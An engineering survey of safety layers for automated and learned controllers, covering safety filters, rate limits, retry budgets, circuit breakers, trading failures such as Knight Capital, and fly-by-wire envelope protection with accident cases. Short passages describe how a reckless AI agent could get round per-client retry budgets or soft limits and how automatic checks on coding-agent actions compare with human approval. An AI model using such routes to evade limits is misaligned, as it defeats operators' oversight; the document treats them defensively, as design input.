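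Simulating the recovery can restore a safety guarantee. Oh and colleagues used learned safety scores to filter commands to a simulated car with more than 40 observed variables, but some violations still occurred. They then built a second filter, which let a command through only if a simulation showed that a learned recovery policy could afterwards stop the car. It had no violations in any of five training runs on either of two tasks. As in Black-Box Simplex, an accurate simulation made it unnecessary to trust the network.

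### Guardrails on a fighter aircraft

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62, a modified F-16. They describe it as the first use of a control strategy based on barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Its recovery manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, and its margin $h$ is the smallest one predicted along that turn. The usual optimisation would also need to know how every part of the predicted path changes with the aircraft's present state, which is expensive to calculate. Guardrails blends two commands instead:

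$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

where $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the blending begins. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set it is 1, and the recovery manoeuvre has full control. Because $\lambda$ depends only on the aircraft's state, Guardrails also dilutes harmless commands near a limit, which a nearest-command filter would let through.

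The team flew 14 test points in September 2024, with human pilots who tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly first above that range and then below it. In another, the pilot repeatedly rolled towards a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross, and Guardrails kept the aircraft flying parallel to it. The hardest tests combined altitude, geofence and acceleration limits, and one of them lasted ten minutes.

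Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude and geofence limits throughout, but the aircraft exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g. The filter capped only the commanded acceleration, on the assumption that the aircraft would follow without overshooting, and the real controls overshot. Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a better model of the controls.

The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. The team could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to. The tests show that the method can work on a real aircraft when pilots deliberately provoke it, but they don't show that failures are rare. A system that failed one test in five would still have about a 4% chance of passing all 14. The team designed Guardrails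 for AI pilots too, but these flights tested it only with human pilots.

### Training a controller behind a filter

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not make a learned controller perform worse, although engineers have often assumed that it does. Their *perfect filter* blocks a command only if it could take the plant out of the largest safe set, and leaves all other commands unchanged. Every safe policy therefore remains available to the learner, and the best policy with the filter performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy. The proof requires the filter to be the same in training and in use and not to change over time, so it does not cover a learner that could edit the filter's limits.

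Adding a filter only after training can make a controller perform worse. On a task where a simulated car drives around a circle, Zhang and colleagues' controller scored 19.2 when it trained with the filter and 9.0 when it trained without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes controllers that learn to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a controller for a drifting car learned faster with a filter and needed fewer corrections as training went on.

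A learning agent may also come to depend on its safety layer. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They compared filters with switching designs, then tested each agent with its safety layer on and off. Agents became dependent only in some cases, and the dependence varied with the random numbers used in training. The table gives the docking success rates for one learning algorithm trained with a switching layer.

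| Task | Penalty when the layer intervened | Success with layer on | Success with layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Penalties made dependence on the layer less likely but did not rule it out. Pendulum agents became severely dependent when they learned from the layer's replacement commands, a method that had also failed in Phan and colleagues' tests. These agents kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with about 28 interventions from the layer, but lasted only about 65 steps on average when it was off.

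Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained with filters had their first successes sooner than agents trained with switches, but then needed more experience to reach high scores. This is probably because a filter steers the agent away from the edge of the safe set, so the agent encounters fewer different situations. The most consistently successful agents had trained without any safety layer and received penalties for breaking rules, an approach acceptable only in a simulator.

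Some designers want to remove the filter after training. *CBF-RL* (2025) used barrier functions to correct and reward a humanoid robot during training, and the robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Removing the filter saves computation but gives up the guarantee it provided. Infrastructure operators have good reason to keep the filter and also test the controller without it in simulation. If the controller is safe only with the filter, one failed sensor in the filter can leave the plant unprotected.

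## Rate limits, action budgets and circuit breakers

Switches and safety filters need a model that predicts where a command will take the plant. Engineers without a model they trust can still limit the commands themselves. A *clamp* sets a fixed minimum and maximum for a command. A *rate limit* restricts how fast the command may change, and an *action budget* restricts how much the controller may do in total over some period. A *circuit breaker*, a software term borrowed from the electrical device, stops activity after abnormal results, such as a run of errors.

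These limits depend little on the plant's current condition, so they block some harmless commands and allow some harmful ones, but they can be enforced with a few lines of code.

### The arithmetic of a rate limit

A rate limit gives people time to react. The most harm a controller can do before someone stops it is

$$H = r\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

where $r$ is the most harm the limit allows per minute, $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time people need to notice the problem, and $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time they then need to stop it.

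Suppose a cooling plant's controller may move a setpoint by 0.5 °C every five minutes. If the operators take 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop the controller, the setpoint can move 2 °C. If nobody intervenes, it can nominally move 144 °C in a day. A rate limit therefore also needs an absolute bound, or clamp. The table shows what different limits allow if the setpoint starts at 5 °C, the clamp is 5 to 8 °C, and the budget is 10 °C of total movement a day.

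| Limits in force | Furthest from start after 20 minutes | Furthest from start after a day | Total movement in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit only | 2 °C | 144 °C | 144 °C |
| Clamp only | 3 °C | 3 °C | 864 °C |
| Rate limit and clamp | 2 °C | 3 °C | 144 °C |
| Rate limit, clamp and budget | 2 °C | 3 °C | 10 °C |

Without the action budget, the rate limit and clamp would still let the setpoint cross its whole range 48 times a day, which could wear out a chiller's compressor.

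Designers can also use the formula in reverse. If the plant can tolerate a change of only 1 °C and people need 20 minutes to respond, the setpoint may move no more than 0.25 °C every five minutes.

The formula is useful only if each step does limited harm. An agent restricted to one command an hour can still delete a database with its first command. The safety layer must also limit how much a single action can affect, as cloud operators do when they apply a change to a few machines at a time.

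Automatic protection may need a rate limit too. Load balancers at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) spread traffic across servers and stop using any that fail health checks. A faulty health check could therefore take many healthy servers out of service at once. In October 2025, AWS had an outage that lasted more than 14 hours, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Afterwards, AWS said it would add a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail (InfoQ, 2025).

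### Circuit breakers and retry budgets

Programs often retry failed requests, and the second attempt usually works. But if a service is failing because it is overloaded, retries add to the load. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a request that passes through five layers of software to reach a database. If every layer tries three times, the load on the database can rise to $3^5 = 243$ times its original level. One server's failure also increases the load on the others, which may then fail. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes this as a failure that grows through positive feedback.

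A software circuit breaker sits between a program and the service it calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, named as if requests were an electric current. While the breaker is *closed*, requests pass through and the breaker counts failures. If too many occur within a set period, it *opens* and rejects every request without contacting the service. After a time-out it becomes *half-open* and lets a few trial requests through. A set number of consecutive successes closes it, and a single failure opens it again. The trial stage protects a recovering service, which may handle a little traffic but would fail again under the full load.

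The time-out is hard to choose. If it is too short, the breaker keeps switching between open and half-open, but if it is too long, programs go on receiving errors after the service has recovered. The default in one of Microsoft's software libraries is five seconds. If several independent databases share one breaker, errors from one can cut off access to the healthy ones.

Amazon's engineers are wary of circuit breakers, arguing that a system that switches abruptly between two modes is hard to test and can take much longer to recover. They prefer to limit retries with a budget. One limit, suggested in slides from a 2018 USENIX conference, is that retries should make up no more than 10% of outgoing requests. Each layer can then increase the load by only about 11%, so five layers multiply it by about 1.7 instead of 243.

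AWS builds a retry budget into the software its customers use to call its services. Under the 2026 rules in AWS's *Retry behavior*, each client starts with 500 tokens. A retry uses 14 tokens after a connection failure or server error, and 5 after the service refuses a request because too many are arriving. If the retry succeeds, the client gets those tokens back. A request that succeeds the first time adds one token, up to the maximum of 500. When the tokens run out, the client reports the error instead of trying again. A full budget therefore covers 35 failed retries at 14 tokens each, or 100 at 5 tokens each.

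AWS says the budget starts to drain at a sustained failure rate of about 22% for errors whose retries use more tokens. That figure fits a service in which each attempt fails independently. If the same requests fail every time, each uses two retries and 28 tokens, and the budget starts to drain when only about one request in 29 fails.

The AWS budget would not contain a reckless agent, because it never blocks a first attempt and each client has its own tokens. An agent could resend a failed command as a new request, or start a second client with a full budget. A budget meant to contain an agent has to be outside the agent's control and count all its actions together. Even then, many sites that each stay within their own limits can cause trouble by acting at the same time.

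Breakers that count errors can also miss harmful commands, which often produce no error. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong files, the computer reports that the command succeeded.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through orders that the stock exchanges accepted and carried out. The US market regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013) traces the loss to a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

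The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the completed shares and did not retest the old function. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on the old function, so on the eighth server the flag started the old function instead. That server kept sending small orders for each of 212 customer orders, even after it had filled them.

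Over about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had a price limit that kept each order within 9.5% of the best market price, but it did not restrict the number of orders, and it did not apply to these 212 because they had arrived before the market opened. The account in which the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second. If losses grew in proportion to the position, an automatic stop at that point would have kept them to about $140,000, plus any losses on orders already sent. The SEC also criticised Knight's position limits for not counting unexecuted orders.

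Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but stopping the router took most of the 45 minutes. The main monitoring screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While the router was still trading, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This started the old function on those servers too.

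A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to block orders that would take them over a preset credit or capital limit. They also had to block apparent duplicates and orders that exceeded price or size limits, singly or over a short period. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check needs no model of the stock market, and here it would have shown millions of orders leaving for 212 entering. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

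Ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems needed general limits. A cap on total exposure could have limited the losses in both cases, even if no one had foreseen the cause.

### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

US exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading in individual stocks, as Gerig and Murphy (2016) describe in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. Each stock has a band of permitted prices around its recent average. If the best price on offer reaches the edge of the band and stays there for more than 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes. In 2015, the band for large stocks was 10% either side of the average during the first 15 minutes of the day and 5% for most of the rest.

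Share prices fell sharply in Asia on 24 August 2015, and US markets opened in turmoil. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. The other 80% of such products had no halts.

The breakers stopped trading as intended, but restarting it went badly. One fund reopened four times between 9:36 and 9:54, and each time trading halted again within 32 seconds. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the investment funds' trade association ICI, attributes this to the exchanges' uncoordinated rules for reopening. NYSE Arca, for example, restarted trading with an auction whose price had to be within 3%, 5% or 10% of the last price, depending on the share price. If the price that matched buyers with sellers was outside that range,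 some orders went unfilled and could push the price straight back to the edge of its band.

Under new rules in the Federal Register (2017), if the auction cannot match the orders within the permitted range, NYSE Arca extends the halt by five minutes and widens the range, repeating this until the auction succeeds. A related order, the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), stopped other exchanges from resuming trading on their own after ten minutes, unless a technical fault prevents the stock's main exchange from reopening. Restarting therefore depends more on whether the market is ready than on a timer.

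A separate breaker was meant to halt the whole market if the S&P 500 share index fell by 7%. A large fund that tracks the index fell 7.8% that morning, but the published index fell only 5.2%, so the breaker did not trip. The breaker was probably relying on stale data. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC's findings, many stocks had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and the index was still using their closing prices from the previous Friday. A halt might not have helped, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40.

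### Setting the threshold

Tightening a threshold reduces *missed stops* but causes more *false stops*, which interrupt harmless activity. Waiting to see whether an abnormal reading persists can reduce false stops. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that most episodes in which a stock reached the edge of its band ended within the 15-second wait. But a fast controller can do more damage during the wait. At its average rate, Knight made about 22,000 trades and lost $2.6 million every 15 seconds.

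One threshold rarely suits every system. Moise and Flaherty found trading pauses in smaller stocks on every day they examined, but in large stocks on only 18% of days, even though the smaller stocks had wider price bands.

Amazon's engineers decide how long a program should wait for a reply by first choosing an acceptable rate of false stops. If they accept giving up too early on 0.1% of requests, for example, they set the limit at the time within which 99.9% of normal requests finish. This method needs only records of normal operation, but it doesn't measure missed stops.

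Comparing costs takes both errors into account. If a false stop costs $C$ and a missed stop costs $M$, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of harm is greater than

$$\frac{C}{C+M}$$

If a false stop costs $1,000 and a missed stop costs $1 million, the breaker should trip when the probability that a stop is needed reaches about 0.1%. A false stop costs much more in plants where stopping can itself do damage.

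Even a low rate of false stops adds up when an agent works quickly. Resilient Cyber reports that an automatic check Anthropic runs on its coding agent's actions wrongly stopped 0.4% of actions in real use. At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would be wrongly stopped about 40 times a day. The check also let through 17% of overeager actions.

A faster controller also takes more actions before people can step in. If operators need 20 minutes to respond, a controller that acts every five minutes takes four actions in that time, while an agent that acts every second takes 1,200. If each action can do the same harm, operators have to slow the agent down or make the stop automatic.

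Asking a person to approve every action is a weak substitute for automatic limits. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of approval requests. In a later Anthropic test described by Hyrax, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automatic check caught 89%. The share people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Needless approval requests may therefore make people more likely to miss dangerous commands later. People are more useful in deciding whether to restart an agent after an automatic stop, when they have time to find out what went wrong.

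## Flight envelope protection in fly-by-wire aircraft

Since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, computers on many airliners have limited what the pilot or autopilot can make the aircraft do. These limits vary with the aircraft's current state, unlike a fixed rate limit. For example, the computers may pass on a pull of the controls unchanged at one speed and reduce it at another.

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. *Flight envelope protection* is the part of the software that keeps the aircraft within its operating envelope. According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), it is meant to allow the best performance and control while reducing the risk that a pilot loses control of the aircraft or overstresses it. The protection normally works like a safety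 filter and leaves the pilot flying, whereas Auto GCAS takes over the F-16 completely.

### From the sidestick to the tail

When an A320 pilot pulls back on the sidestick, sensors convert its position into a signal for the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). In normal flight, the signal specifies a target *load factor* rather than an angle for the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. Load factor is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight and equals 1 g in level flight. The computer limits the target if necessary, compares it with the measured load factor, and calculates how far to move the elevators. Hydraulic actuators then move them. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the target returns to about 1 g and the aircraft roughly holds its flight path. Moving the stick sideways sets a target roll rate.

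The rules that turn stick movements into surface movements are a *control law*. *Normal law* applies when the system is healthy, and on the A320 it has these limits:

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to 2.5 g with flaps retracted, 0 to 2 g with flaps extended |
| Bank angle | 67° with the stick held fully over, returning to 33° on release |
| Pitch angle | 30° nose up (less at low speed), 15° nose down |
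| Angle of attack | A maximum set below the stall |
| Speed | Automatic nose-up command above about 350 knots or Mach 0.82 |

In a level turn at bank angle $\phi$, the load factor is $1/\cos\phi$, which is 1.2 g at 33° and just under 2.6 g at 67°. A level turn steeper than 67° would therefore exceed the load factor limit even if there were no bank limit.

The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle the wing *stalls*, which means the airflow separates from it and lift falls. When the aircraft nears that angle, the stick position sets an angle of attack instead of a load factor, and pulling the stick fully back gives the highest angle the computers allow.

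This maximum falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes how test pilots first fly without the protection to measure the limit at each Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). They then tune the protection until even a full pull on the stick keeps the aircraft within the limit.

### Hard and soft limits

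Airbus uses *hard limits*, which a pilot cannot exceed in normal law. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft have *soft limits*, which resist the pilot but give way to extra force. Airways' *Airbus flight laws* sums up Boeing's approach as "command, don't constrain". If a Boeing 777 banks beyond 35°, for example, the control wheel pushes back towards 30°, but the pilot can hold the steeper angle by pushing harder.

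The main argument for hard limits is that a pilot can use the aircraft's full performance without having to judge where the limit is. Airbus' *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) tells crews to pull fully back if necessary and rely on the protection when they must suddenly avoid the ground or another aircraft. With a soft limit, a startled pilot has to find the boundary by feel and may stop short of it or go past it.

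Supporters of soft limits reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Airliner structures must also withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, so a pilot who exceeds 2.5 g may damage the aircraft but still save it. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific before its crew pulled out at around 5 g. A hard limit could have made that recovery impossible, but limits on bank and pitch might also have prevented the dive.

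A hard limit can also be badly designed. *NTSB Cites Flight Control Laws in Praetor 500 Accident* (Thurber, 2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the control laws of an angle-of-attack limiter in the probable cause of a business jet's hard landing in 2023. SKYbrary's *SE040*, an industry safety recommendation for new aircraft designs, calls for protection against stalls and steep banks "using hard or soft limits".

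### What the crew loses when the law changes

The protections need reliable data and working computers. FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide from a flight simulator project, lists the failures that change the control law. Normal law survives any single failure of a sensor, computer, or electrical or hydraulic system. Certain double or triple failures lead to *alternate law*. *Direct law*, in which the control surfaces follow the stick, applies mainly after the failure of two or three inertial reference units, which measure the aircraft's attitude and motion. If all electrical power is lost, the crew still has a mechanical trim wheel and rudder pedals.

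| Protection on the A320 | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Kept | Lost |
| Pitch and bank angle | Lost | Lost |
| Angle of attack | Soft limit or none | Stall warning only |
| High speed | Soft limit or none | Overspeed warning only |

Airbus has been adding protections that keep working after these failures. One, a pitch limit in alternate law, delays a stall if the pilot keeps pulling back. According to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), 20% of the A320 fleet and none of the A330 fleet had this limit.

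When the control law changes, a message appears in the cockpit, and amber crosses replace the green marks that show the limits on the pilots' displays. The aircraft may still feel much the same in pitch, because the stick also commands a load factor in alternate law. A crew that misses the change may not realise that pulling fully back can now stall the aircraft. Because a stall warning may mean that the aircraft has left normal law, Airbus tells pilots to begin stall recovery as soon as they hear one.

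### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigators' findings, the flight control system reacted as designed by rejecting the air data, disconnecting the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changing to a control law with fewer protections. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

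SKYbrary's *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* reports that one pilot acknowledged alternate law and its protections on the cockpit recording. But neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots did not recover from the stall.

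The airspeed readings returned to normal within about a minute, but the change of control law was latched, so the angle-of-attack protection stayed off.

The French BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) also explains why the stall warning later stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The software treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without a valid reading. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose and the warning started again. The crew could easily have thought the danger had passed when the warning stopped.

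Airbus has since found a way to estimate airspeed without the pitot tubes. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023) describes a backup that uses the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load factor. The physics is simple, because the lift must equal the weight $W$ times the load factor $n$:

$$q = \frac{nW}{S\,C_L(\alpha)}$$

Here $S$ is the wing area, $C_L(\alpha)$ is the known lift coefficient at angle of attack $\alpha$, and $q$ is the pressure of the oncoming air, from which the computer can calculate the airspeed. A pilot can use this estimate even if all the pitot tubes freeze at the same time, but it depends on accurate angle-of-attack sensors.

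### Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829

In two other cases, the protection stayed active but used false data. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, spikes in the angle-of-attack data caused the flight computers to pitch the aircraft down. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A second, milder pitch-down followed, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

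The computers had three angle-of-attack readings, so one bad unit should not have been able to corrupt the value they used. But they normally averaged two of the readings and checked each of those two against the median of all three. If either was far from the median, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then went back to using current data. A second spike at that moment could enter the average.

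If two sensors correctly read 2° and the third jumps to 50°, the middle value is still 2°, but the average of one good reading and the bad one is 26°, enough to make the computers react as if the aircraft were about to stall. Airbus redesigned the calculation so that bad data from any one unit could not affect it (ATSB, 2011). The original method had otherwise worked well. This failure was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, according to an extract from the investigators' report in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*.

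Choosing the middle of three readings works only if at least two are right. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich, was climbing through about 31,000 feet when it pitched down and lost roughly 4,000 feet. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found that two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at nearly the same angle earlier in the climb. Because those two agreed, the flight computers disregarded the sensor that still worked.

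The frozen readings were harmless at first, but as the aircraft climbed and its Mach number rose, the permitted angle of attack fell below them. The protection then lowered the nose, although the wing was not close to stalling. The crew levelled off by holding the stick back. After consulting the airline's engineers, they switched off one of the air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law and stopped the false protection. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered a similar emergency procedure for other crews, warning that in the worst case even a full pull on the stick might not stop the descent.

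If three sensors each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of freezing on a flight, two or more would freeze on about three flights in a million. But sensors of the same type in the same cloud do not freeze independently, so that figure could be far too low.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Cables still linked the pilots' controls to the hydraulic system that moved the elevators, so the 737 MAX was not fly-by-wire in the sense used here. Boeing had added software called MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines made its nose too easy to raise at high angles of attack. If a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the whole tailplane to push the nose down.

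On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high. Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, traced the error to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. MCAS could move the tailplane by up to 2.5° in about nine seconds. The pilots could reverse this with electric trim switches, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea.

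MCAS limited each movement but not their total. The KNKT found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered repeated activation by a false reading. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

After that crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told crews to use those cut-out switches. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, one sensor again gave a false high reading, and the pilots switched off the electric trim. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air prevented them from turning the trim wheel by hand. They restored power to the electric trim, MCAS moved the tailplane again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that it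 was a cause, but argued that the final report gave too little weight to how the crew had managed the aircraft's speed.

Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5°. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots could in principle override the original MCAS too, but the method for doing so did not work at the speed flight 302 had reached.

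### The A320 fleet action of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without any command while cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US investigation records.

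This time, the suspected fault was in a flight computer instead of a sensor. Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Airbus has not published which data it believes were corrupted. *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus's 28 November notice to airlines, identifies the weakness only in one type of ELAC running software version L104. It warns that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

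The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, around 60% of the A320-family fleet in service. Regulators required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before carrying passengers again, in most cases by reverting to the previous software, L103+. Airbus estimated the job would take three working hours. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 1,000 older aircraft needed different hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to an Airbus (2025) update. In the United States, about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft covered by the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) may have needed the change.

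The withdrawn software, L104, was meant to improve the safety layer but had apparently introduced a new way for it to fail. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) had listed L104 under "enhanced flight envelope protection availability", and FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes it as designed to protect against loss of control in flight.

The Sun may not have been responsible. According to *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, no solar proton storm was in progress on 30 October, and a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause. Airbus still had reason to act quickly, because a solar storm on 11 November raised radiation at airliner altitudes to nearly ten times its usual level.

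Bit flips are probably common at cruising altitude, and well-designed aircraft systems contain their effects. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), a software engineer who worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear describes keeping three copies of each critical value so that the program could find and repair a corrupted one. Daniels suspects that L104 added functions that lacked such protection and that the other computer channels did not check. This is an informed guess, as the NTSB has not published a final cause. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) kept the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but allowed airlines to fit other approved ELAC versions as well as L103+.

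### Matching authority to the data

A protection should have less power over the controls when its data are less certain. It might enforce a hard limit while independent measurements agree, change to a soft limit when one is missing, and give only a warning when measurements conflict and the correct one cannot be identified. Alternate law and the revised MCAS apply parts of this idea. The Lufthansa flight showed that identical sensors can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement alone does not justify a hard limit.

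A different kind of measurement can help. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly

$$\alpha \approx \theta - \gamma$$

where $\theta$ is the pitch angle and $\gamma$ is the angle at which the aircraft is climbing or descending. An inertial unit can measure both without an angle-of-attack sensor. If the nose is 2° up in level flight, a reading of 50° must be wrong. The check is much weaker against a small error. At 230 metres per second, an upward gust of 5 metres per second changes the angle of attack by about 1.2°, so a sensor frozen a degree or two from the true value could look normal.

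Reducing the protection's authority leaves more to the pilots, often in bad weather with instruments missing. Because the autopilot handles most routine flying, the pilots may have little recent practice flying by hand when it disconnects. They need a simple way to keep the aircraft safe while they work out what has failed. For unreliable airspeed, crews learn standard combinations of pitch and engine power that keep the aircraft flying. If the crew of Air France 447 had kept roughly the pitch and power they already had, the aircraft would probably have stayed in level flight until the airspeed readings returned.

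### How far the comparison with learned controllers goes

A learned controller's safety layer can fail in the same ways as an aircraft's flight envelope protection. Its sensors can drift together, and an update to the command check can introduce a fault at every site at once, so operators need a tested older version ready to restore. People who take over from a learned controller may be out of practice, and they need to know which limits are still working.

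Aircraft are unusually well suited to envelope protection. Their dynamics are well known and change slowly, and test pilots can measure the limits before passengers fly. Thousands of nearly identical aircraft then fly millions of hours, which can reveal faults too rare for testing to find. A cooling plant, by contrast, changes as its equipment ages and the building's use changes, and engineers may alter a cloud platform several times a day, so limits measured last year may no longer be right.

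Pilots and AI controllers may also differ in how close they stay to the limits. Airbus notes that its angle-of-attack protection does not activate in normal operations, because pilots usually stay well away from the stall. A controller trained to save energy may run close to a temperature limit all day if that saves energy. It would then test the safety layer far more often than a pilot does, and a small sensor error would matter more.

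A soft limit would offer little protection against a reckless agent, which might try to overcome resistance that a pilot would take as a warning. As with Auto GCAS, human operators still need a way to switch the protection off. They also need enough independent information to know when to do so. The Lufthansa crew, for example, consulted the airline's engineers before switching off an air data unit.

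## Independent shutdown systems in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants separate protection from ordinary control, unlike aircraft, where flight envelope protection uses the same computers and sensors as ordinary flight control. A plant's *basic process control system* holds pressures, temperatures and flows near their setpoints, while an independent *safety instrumented system* handles shutdown. Course slides from Purdue University show the safety system with its own pressure transmitter and valve, alongside those of the ordinary controls.

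The trip is separate from the ordinary controls because a fault in those controls, such as a pressure transmitter stuck at a low reading, is one of the main problems it has to handle. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) places an operator's response to an alarm between ordinary control and the trip.

### From sensor to valve

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group, works through a typical high-pressure trip. Three transmitters measure the same pressure and send their readings to a *logic solver*, a computer built for safety functions. If at least two readings are above the limit, the logic solver signals two shut-off valves to close, and closing either one is enough.

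In the usual design, each valve needs electrical power to stay open, and a spring closes it if the power fails. A cut cable therefore stops the plant instead of leaving it unprotected.

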